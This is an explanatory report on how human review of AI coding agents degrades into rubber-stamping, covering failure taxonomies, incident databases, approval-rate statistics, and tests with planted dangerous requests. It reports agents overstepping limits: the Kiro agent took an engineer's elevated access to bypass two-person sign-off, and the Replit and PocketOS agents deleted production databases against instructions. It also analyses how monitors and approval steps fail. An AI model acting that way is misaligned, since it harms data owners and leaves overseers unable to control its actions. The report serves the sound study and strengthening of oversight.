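In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues classify the ordinary case of this failure as "oversight saturation". The volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention, so they trust the agents too much or approve repeated requests without thinking.

Reid and colleagues distinguish this failure from the conditions that lead to it and any harm that follows. The main condition, or risk factor, is that agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can scrutinise. Adding agents makes this worse because their activity adds up. The harm may come much later or not at all, and reviewers can be saturated long before anything dangerous gets past them. A company can therefore record saturation without waiting for an accident, which most of the loss-of-control schemes don't allow.

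They suggest six controls:

- Set a maximum load for each reviewer, and slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds it.
- Let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.
- Give reviewers tools that search and summarise the agents' logs.
- Give reviewers the power to intervene as well as approve.
- Insert known-bad requests among the real ones and measure how many the reviewers catch.
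- Reserve some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

For the first control, Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent per request, how often requests are escalated or overridden, and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. They don't suggest a maximum load, so each deployer has to find its own. The detection rate for planted errors is the best guide, because the other figures can look good when a reviewer approves everything quickly.

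The report also describes a neighbouring failure, oversight illegibility. When several agents work on a task, the reasons for an action may be spread across their separate logs, and a reviewer with plenty of time still can't work out what happened. More reviewers would relieve saturation but leave this problem untouched. (Reid and colleagues write about systems of two or more agents, but one busy coding agent can saturate its user just as well.)

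#### Failures between people and agents

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, derived their categories from real incidents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, for agents and kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent caused harm through its interaction with people. From these they developed 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident can belong to several modes.

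| Stage | Failure modes, with the number of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role (88), unclear provenance (224), limited visibility (38), insufficient control (81), boundary violation (261) |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected (152), no timely intervention (60), intervention or handoff failure (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over time | Behavioural drift (56), overextended authority (44), unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency (54) |

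Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 more relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 in total, though all 23 fitted the existing modes.

Wang and colleagues also divided the incidents by how much the agent did on its own. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. All 12 modes occurred at both levels. They argue from this that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, and that a better model alone may not help. This is a useful argument against blaming the user. But the two levels are too coarse to compare forms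 of oversight, since approving a plan beforehand and only reading a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy.

The 12 modes don't include approval without checking, but Wang and colleagues discuss it as one of four ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip the step, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to restrain it, or the reviewer can gradually start approving actions without checking them.

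The paper illustrates inherited authority with an incident from December 2025, when an Amazon coding agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took over an engineer's elevated access. That let it bypass a rule requiring two people to sign off on changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. For the rubber stamp, the paper cites earlier research instead of an incident, probably because a news report can establish that someone approved an action but seldom whether they read it first.

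The nearest mode is dependency, which includes people who gradually stop supervising a system because it keeps working. Only five of the 54 dependency incidents involved high autonomy. In one, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months died when the car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the driver had held the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. Unusually, there was a record of what the supervisor was doing, whereas a permission prompt provides no comparable record.

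### Coding one deleted database

An invented example shows how much the choice of framework matters. A developer has spent four hours working with a coding agent that needs approval for each action, and has approved 79 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. The developer then asks the agent to clear old records from a test database. The agent picks up the wrong settings and proposes a command that would delete the live production database, which holds customers' data. The eightieth prompt shows the command, including the production address. The developer approves it after two seconds, and the latest backup is a week old.

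| Framework | Likely code | What the record leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT repository, if the coder focuses on the developer | Overreliance and unsafe use; human, unintentional, after deployment | Why the agent chose the wrong database |
| MIT repository, if the coder focuses on the agent | Lack of capability or robustness; AI, unintentional, after deployment | That a person approved the command |
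| OWASP's top ten | Human-agent trust exploitation, if the agent's explanation misled the developer | Whether the developer read the explanation |
| OWASP's older list | Overwhelming the human in the loop | What the prompt showed |
| Reid and colleagues | Oversight saturation | Whether the workload was really too high |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation and no effective repair | That the developer had a chance to refuse |

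The two MIT codes describe the same event, but the first implies training the developer and the second implies waiting for a better model. Neither implies the simplest fix, giving the agent a password that works only on the test database. The timing code doesn't help, because the harm came after deployment but someone may have given the agent its access well before.

Oversight saturation fits this case only in part. Eighty prompts in four hours is one every three minutes. If a proper review takes one minute, reviewing takes a third of the developer's time, so the agent was not outpacing them. The developer still stopped reading the prompts. By Reid and colleagues' definition, this is the symptom of saturation without its main cause. Because the developer had time to review, adding a second reviewer would probably not have helped.

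In the taxonomy of interaction failures, this case is a boundary violation because the developer had asked for changes to the test database only. It also counts as "no effective repair" because a week of data is gone. "No timely intervention" applies only if nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action. Wang and colleagues apply it to a real case at a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Here, the developer had a prompt on the screen, but it is disputed whether the eightieth prompt of an afternoon is a meaningful opportunity, so anyone classifying the case would have to assume an answer.

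Real incidents are also hard to classify. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database although the founder had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues classify this as insufficient control, a fault in the user's means of constraining the agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a rogue agent, a category that covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. A count of interaction failures would include the incident under the first classification but might exclude it under the second.

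The definitions of loss of control give a different set of answers:

| Definition or scheme | Does the example count? | What the record leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 editions | No, because the developer can still stop the agent | The whole event |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful, because the developer could have refused | Whether anyone was really directing the agent |
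| Stix and colleagues | Yes, as a Deviation, the mildest category | Whether the reviewer would miss the next one too |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Only if the coder treats the mix-up as pursuit of the wrong goal | The reviewer |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, because the system left its safety constraints | Which part of the control loop failed, unless someone analyses it |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Yes, if the company can't restore the data in time to prevent serious harm | The 79 earlier approvals |
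| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Only if the loss keeps the company from reliably achieving its goals | Failures that the company can absorb |

Better incident forms would solve some of this. Wang and colleagues list five facts that neither public database records: how autonomous the agent was, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. These facts would have been valuable in the Kiro and PocketOS cases. In the example, though, two of them would make the oversight look excellent, because an approval step existed and no other action came between the human input and the harm. To reveal the problem, the form would also have to include what the prompt displayed and some evidence of whether the developer had looked at it.

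### How researchers measure these hazards

#### Asking experts

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate all 24 risks in the MIT repository. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

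For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The levels covered ten kinds of harm. For financial loss, "minor" ended at $1 million, "severe" ran from $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. Knight Capital's loss would be severe on this scale, and the deleted database would probably be minor unless the company was large. The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it.

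Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both lists. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm. Five risks stayed above 10%, but neither of the two in the human-computer interaction domain did.

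The gap between eighth and 20th has several possible explanations. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone could name any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may seem more striking. They also suggest that the severity scale misses some of what worried people. That seems likely here, because none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale is a loss of skill, attention or judgement. Experts could rate overreliance only by its eventual effects, such as deaths or financial losses.

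The catastrophe figures warrant caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The category is also very broad, so an expert who rated overreliance may have been thinking of lonely teenagers who rely on chatbots, or doctors who follow bad advice, without considering permission prompts at all.

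The experts judged AI users highly vulnerable to nearly all the risks but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing those risks. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI, and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Classifying nominal oversight as a human-computer interaction hazard therefore doesn't imply that the human should have tried harder.

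The survey is of little use to a company that wants to assess its own reviewers, because it covers worldwide harm over five years, not what any particular reviewer would stop.

#### Reading what companies disclose

A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined individual companies using 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched the documents for statements that acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people checked every classification. A statement counted if the company recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response.

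| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 companies (estimate, with 95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, the most widely acknowledged | 41% | 18.5% (12.4 to 24.6) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% (0.6 to 5.5) |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% (0.4 to 3.1) |

The estimates for the human-computer interaction risks rest on very few companies. The sample's weighting implies that only one of the 100 smaller companies acknowledged overreliance and none acknowledged loss of human agency. The low figures still suggest that companies rarely discuss these hazards in public, even though nearly all of the largest 100 deploy AI in some form.

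Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or the reverse, so a missing disclosure doesn't prove neglect. They had hoped to match each risk to the measures a company took against it. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure, but they rarely gave enough detail to tell which risk it addressed. A customer who reads in a supplier's annual report that people oversee its AI agents therefore learns almost nothing about what problems those people catch.

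Developers inside a company may not know whether human oversight works either. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agent products. Each drew a diagram of one risk, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls meant to interrupt them. The controls they used included human oversight, but the developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. They also tended to prioritize risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption or the needs of clients.

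The study covers only IBM, which had an AI ethics board and governance tools, so its developers were probably better supported than most. If they could not tell whether a control was effective, an outsider who relies on public documents has little chance of doing so. The problem can also stay hidden in the diagrams, because they depict "human approval" the same way whether or not anyone reads the prompts.

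#### Counting incidents

Incident counts at least concern things that happened. In Wang and colleagues' figures, 54 of the 60 cases without a timely chance to intervene involved high autonomy, which fits the earlier arithmetic about how fast agents act. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that such figures reflect what people have reported, not how common each failure is. The public databases over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-language news. Reid and colleagues add that companies seldom disclose the subtler failures they find internally, because they have reputations to protect.

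The counts also lack a denominator. Nobody knows how many prompts reviewers answered in the same period, how many of those were dangerous, or how many of the dangerous ones they refused. A refusal that prevents harm never enters the data, because Wang and colleagues, like the databases, include only cases in which something went wrong.

A company's own incident record has the same weakness. Suppose a dangerous request reaches a team once every ten years on average, at random. A team whose reviewers catch 90% of such requests has about a 99% chance of a year without an incident. A team that approves everything still has about a 90% chance, so a clean year is almost as likely without review as with good review. Even over ten years, the team that approves everything has more than a one-in-three chance of avoiding an incident. An accident is much stronger evidence, because in any given year it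 is about ten times as likely without review as with good review, but that evidence comes only after the harm. To learn sooner whether its reviewers are checking, a company has to test them with requests it already knows are dangerous.

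## Reading usage records for signs of nominal oversight

Tests with planted requests take time to prepare, but a company may already have records of what its AI agents did and how people responded. These records can point to reviewers who have stopped checking, although every warning sign also has an innocent explanation. They can't show what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch, because ordinary logs don't mark which requests were dangerous.

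A company first has to collect the right data. According to *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (GitHub, 2026), organisations can make GitHub's Copilot coding agent send usage data to a central collector, and can choose whether to include the content of prompts and tool use. Without the content, a company can count approvals but can't see what people approved. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

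The log should also show who gave each answer. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology startup where someone other than the author had to approve certain code changes. A coding agent working through the tech lead's account submitted the approvals for 71 changes to the main version of the product, or 27% of the 263 total reported in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026). The platform recorded these approvals exactly as it would have recorded the tech lead's own. The tech lead may have made some of the decisions and had the agent submit them, but nobody kept a record of that.

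### What an approval rate can prove

Anthropic reported the 97% approval rate mentioned earlier, the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, in an August 2026 post. It had reported 93% in March. The August post says a rate this high suggests that many users click through reflexively, which may be true, but the rate alone can't show it.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Two reviewers each refuse 30 requests, one after reading them and the other at random:

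| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Safe requests refused, out of 990 | 21 | 29.7 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |

The approval rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate, because nobody can catch more dangerous requests than they refuse:

catch rate ≤ share of requests refused ÷ share of requests that are dangerous

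If 10% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who refused 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If only 1% were dangerous, the same reviewer could have caught them all, so the refusal rate alone would not show whether any were missed.

Figures from other companies suggest that the share is low. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. An automated reviewer refused seven of those. It therefore approved 99%, more than Claude Code's users do, yet in separate tests it refused about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks.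 Even if all of those were dangerous, and Claude Code's users faced the same share, the limit on their catch rate would be 75%. (Refusals by software are only a rough guide to danger, and each company sends different actions to review.)

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have improved. Anthropic introduced auto mode around the time of the first figure, so different people may have been answering the prompts by August. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure.

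Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, a higher rate than for prompts, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that they scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, since a plan is easier to understand than a shell command, but a plan also contains many decisions. If a plan had 16 steps and a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of such plans. The whole difference could therefore arise even if users scrutinised each step no more closely than they scrutinise a prompt. People also reject plans because they want something done differently, and those rejections are little evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

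### How long decisions take and when refusals happen

The time per decision runs from when a prompt appears to when someone answers it. If a person reads four words a second, a 60-word script takes 15 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after two seconds hasn't read it all, although they may have recognised it.

A long approval time proves much less than a short one, because the reviewer may have been daydreaming or dealing with another agent. Cursor found that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. If one of these users leaves a prompt waiting for ten minutes and then glances at it for two seconds, the log makes it look as if they deliberated for ten minutes. The share of approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the prompt is therefore a better indicator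 of nominal oversight than the average approval time.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends tracking the edit rate, which is how often people change a proposed action before allowing it. An edit is good evidence that someone read the request. A low edit rate proves little, though, because many prompts only let people approve or reject the action.

Comparing refusal rates early and late in a session can help detect habituation, which would make people refuse less after many prompts. Anthropic found this decline in its experiment with planted commands. In ordinary logs, however, the refusal rate can fall even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose half of all sessions belong to users who refuse 6% of requests and stop after 20 prompts, and the other half belong to users who refuse 1% and continue to 100 prompts. The refusal rate would be 3.5% over the first 20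 prompts and 1% after that, because the stricter users had left.

The requests also change during a session. An agent may stop proposing something the user refused earlier, so refusals can fall even if the user is reviewing just as carefully. It is fairer to compare how the same person answered similar commands early and late in a session, using only long sessions.

### Actions that never produce a prompt

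A standing permission is a rule that lets an agent take a certain kind of action without asking each time. Standing permissions make the approval rate misleading because the rate covers only the actions the user was asked about. If an agent tries to run 1,000 commands, standing permissions allow 800 of them, and the user approves 194 of the other 200, the approval rate is 97%, but the user was asked about only a fifth of the commands.

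According to a post by Anthropic, in June 2026 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The post says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python program can delete files or send data. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about 24% and 48% of users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission. The post also says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

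Figures from outside Anthropic are lower but come from an unusual sample. UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5% of the files gave permission to run any Python program and 22.2% gave permission to delete files. Only 1.1% had a rule prohibiting anything. Developers normally keep these files out of shared projects, so those who published them may be less careful than most or may have been working on unimportant projects. UpGuard also counted files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counted users. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of staff allowed every command beginning with "python", but did not give a number.

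A settings file shows what an agent may do without asking, which can differ from what it does. The user may never have needed a particular rule, or may run the agent in a sandbox where the actions it allows can do little damage. Claude Code ignores the broadest rules in auto mode and applies them again when the user leaves that mode. A company should therefore count the actions that ran under each rule and look first at those that reached outside the sandbox.

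Sessions with permission prompts switched off are a more direct sign of nominal oversight. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% includes anyone who did either just once, so it is weak evidence of routine behaviour.

The 25% figure could understate the problem because it counts sessions, not actions. If sessions without prompts average four times as many actions as the others, they account for 57% of all actions. The figure could also overstate the problem if many of those sessions run on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them. Records from after August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default, need to be analyzed separately because a session without prompts may now have an automated reviewer.

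### Anthropic's study of millions of interactions

The largest published study of such records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but they could see only single actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, so they took a random sample of 998,481 of those actions. Claude classified the data. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

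In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic describes the growth in auto-approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but part of it could reflect differences between users. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show how much they had changed.

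Interruption counts are also a mixed sign, because they mostly measure users steering the agent. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, about 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A company that wants to know about safety should therefore count the interruptions that stopped a risky action.

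Among agents built by other companies, the study found signs of human involvement in 73% of actions overall. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says the gap likely exists because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant agents more freedom.

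These percentages are upper limits because, in manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. One cause was text written by a person who wasn't directing the agent, such as a message the agent was moderating. However, a customer's staff may check the results later without Anthropic being able to see that they did. Involvement is also a much weaker condition than oversight, since someone who types a request and walks away counts as involved.

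The study also estimated that 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This share shows how much of an agent's work a person would have to check beforehand because nobody could undo it later. The figure is an average across very different agents, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. An agent that answers customers' emails might do something irreversible in every task. Claude judged each action separately, so it could miss harm from a series of individually reversible steps, and it could not always tell real use from a test. A company should therefore calculate the share for its own agents and check a sample of the classifications by hand.

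### Have users stopped overseeing or changed how they do it?

In February, Anthropic concluded that experienced users were moving from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it. In August, it described users who approve nearly every prompt as clicking through by reflex. Both accounts can be true, because the first is mainly about people who have turned prompts off and the second is about people who still answer them. However, Anthropic had a product to promote in the August post, which announced that software would take over most approvals.

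The February account predicts that people watch the sessions in which they have turned prompts off. If they had stopped overseeing instead, those sessions would run with few interruptions. The published averages can't distinguish between these possibilities. Assume that turns divide between the two kinds of session in the same proportions as the sessions do, with 20% auto-approved for new users and 40% for experienced ones. Two very different patterns would then produce the same totals:

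| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody watches: interruptions in auto-approved turns | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody watches: interruptions in other turns | 6.25% | 15% |
| People watch: interruptions in auto-approved turns | 21% | 21% |
| People watch: interruptions in other turns | 1% | 1% |
| Average in both patterns | 5% | 9% |

Actual oversight probably falls between these two extremes. But the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that anyone is watching the sessions that most need oversight. Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the rise, including that experienced users take on harder tasks, which require more input.

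The Decoder's caution about these figures has some basis, since about 91% of experienced users' turns still run without interruption. But the low interruption rate isn't decisive either, because the median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds and a user who notices a mistake may wait until the agent has finished.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, but they objected to what it had done after around 46% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. The rate was about the same when the agent had written nearly all the code. This is good evidence that these developers were still paying attention, though people who publish their sessions may be more engaged than most.

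Objecting to a result can't reverse a deletion, however, and may not catch subtle faults. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together. The two groups had similar rates of objection but not similar security, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives less support to the idea that people replace one kind of check with another. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access, although 57% of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The associations were weak to moderate, and the answers were self-reported.

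A person is also less likely to be watching each agent when running several at once, as most of Cursor's heaviest users do. Anthropic describes a company, Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and have finished changes ready for review in the morning. Leaving agents unwatched isn't necessarily negligent, but oversight then relies on limits set beforehand and checks afterwards.

"Interruption" can also mean opposite things in different companies' figures. Anthropic counts people stopping the agent, while Cursor counts the software interrupting the user to ask something. Cursor reports at least one such interruption in about 7% of chats that use its automated reviewer. A fall in that figure would mean that the software asks people less often, not that people stop the agent less often.

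More detailed records could distinguish users who have changed their method from users who have given up:

| What to examine | If people watch and interrupt | If people have stopped overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions in sessions with prompts off | More common than in similar sessions with prompts | Rare, or mostly because the agent is slow |
| The same user before and after turning prompts off | Interruptions rise | Interruptions stay level or fall |
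| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent first goes wrong | Late, or only after visible damage |
| Whether the session is on screen | Visible for most of the run | Hidden behind other work, or running overnight |
| Risky actions that the user had not asked for | Users often stop them | They usually finish |

The first two comparisons need only data that Anthropic already has, since its Claude Code records link approval settings to interruptions within a session. Tracking what is on someone's screen would be far more intrusive, and a visible window doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. The last comparison is the most relevant to safety and the hardest to make from logs. Someone has to identify the risky actions, and ordinary work may include too few of them to judge any one reviewer.

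## Testing reviewers with planted dangerous actions

A company can test its reviewers by planting requests it knows are dangerous among the real ones. If it plants 20 and a reviewer refuses 16, the reviewer's catch rate on planted requests is 80%.

### How to run the test

The harness already holds each action until someone answers the prompt, so it can run a test without putting anything at risk. It keeps the real prompt back, shows a planted one in its place, records the answer and then shows the real prompt. The planted command never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. The person setting up the test has five things to do:

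1. Choose dangerous actions that could come up in the reviewer's own work. The company's incident log is a good source. The set should include subtle cases, such as a deletion pattern that matches too many branches, as well as obvious ones.
2. Fit each planted prompt to the task. A command that drops a database would stand out in a session about font sizes, and the reviewer might catch it only because it looks odd.
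3. Vary when the planted prompts appear, so that some come among the first ten prompts and others after fifty or more.
4. Add safe requests that look alarming, such as a command that deletes a temporary folder. Someone who refuses everything with the word "delete" in it would otherwise get a perfect score.
5. Record the answer, the time it took, and anything the reviewer did first, such as opening the script that the command would run.

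Swapping the text of an approval prompt tests only the reviewer's decision at that prompt. The company can test people who rely instead on a sandbox or on interrupting the agent by letting the planted action run in a disposable copy of the system and seeing whether anything stops it.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it is about 71% to 87%. A team can get a useful average sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but the average may hide one person who approves everything.

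Planting too many dangerous requests distorts the result, because people tend to miss fewer of them when they are common. A company that plants many of them for one week will probably overestimate how well its reviewers do during the rest of the year. If it plants at the same rate all year, the higher catch rate may last.

### What airports have learned from false threat images

Many airports test baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without that image. Screeners in the European Union who score below a set threshold have to take extra training.

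In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 false threat images. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the airport was monitoring them. The average catch rate rose to about 90% over that period.

The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. Planted images can therefore show which screeners are better, but Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of the images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

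Part of the reason may be that the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample taken from 600 images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a large gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may then learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. A planted permission prompt could have the same problem if, for example, it appeared slightly more slowly than real ones or lacked the agent's usual explanation.

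In the airport study, Buser and colleagues also found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, at a reliability of 0.7. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.) They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. If a company planted requests at the airport's rate of 2.9%, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need about 14 weeks to see the first 100. The number needed for permission prompts may differ, depending on how much reviewers vary and how hard the planted actions are to spot.

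Screeners also become less accurate as they tire. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of false-image data in which, under a high workload, the catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

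Buser and colleagues could not calculate false-alarm rates for airport screeners, because the machines recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those rejections were for liquids or laptops. A test of permission prompts can measure false alarms by including requests that look alarming but are safe and counting how often reviewers reject them.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

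The largest published test of this kind on people supervising an AI agent is in Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

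Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer behind auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Anthropic reports that the software blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the software allowed. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

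| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the software and a person, 943 of the 1,053 would have failed, or 89.6%. The software alone stopped 89.0%. The person's contribution is the difference:

added catch rate = dangerous actions that only the person stops ÷ all dangerous actions = 6 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 0.6%

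This directly measures nominal oversight, because it counts only the dangerous actions whose outcome the person changes. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six cases, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (about 0.2% to 1.2%) would be a small contribution.

A human reviewer's added catch rate depends on what other protections are in place. Without the automated reviewer, the testers' added catch rate would have been the full 13.6%, which is still poor. The same person can therefore be somewhat useful at one company and almost useless at another. A company that relies on a sandbox should likewise calculate the rate without the planted actions that the sandbox would have blocked.

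Testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the software missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two kinds of mistake had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands resembled harmless ones, so both missed them. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes independent mistakes, would overstate the protection from having both safeguards.

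Whether stopping an extra 0.6% of dangerous actions is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed one could do. At that rate, people who review every command stop one extra dangerous action in every 176. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that means reviewing about 176,000 prompts, or roughly 490 hours of work at ten seconds each. That much work might be justified to protect a bank's payment records, but not a scratch file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which makes sense only if they review them much more carefully than the testers reviewed theirs.

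### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic published these results to promote its own automated reviewer, and it has not released the list of commands. The automated reviewer is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test set made up mostly of such actions would favour it. This is more of a problem for the automated reviewer's 89% than for the human reviewers' 13.6%, because people should also be able to recognise a clearly dangerous command. An independent group could settle this by repeating the experiment with its own commands.

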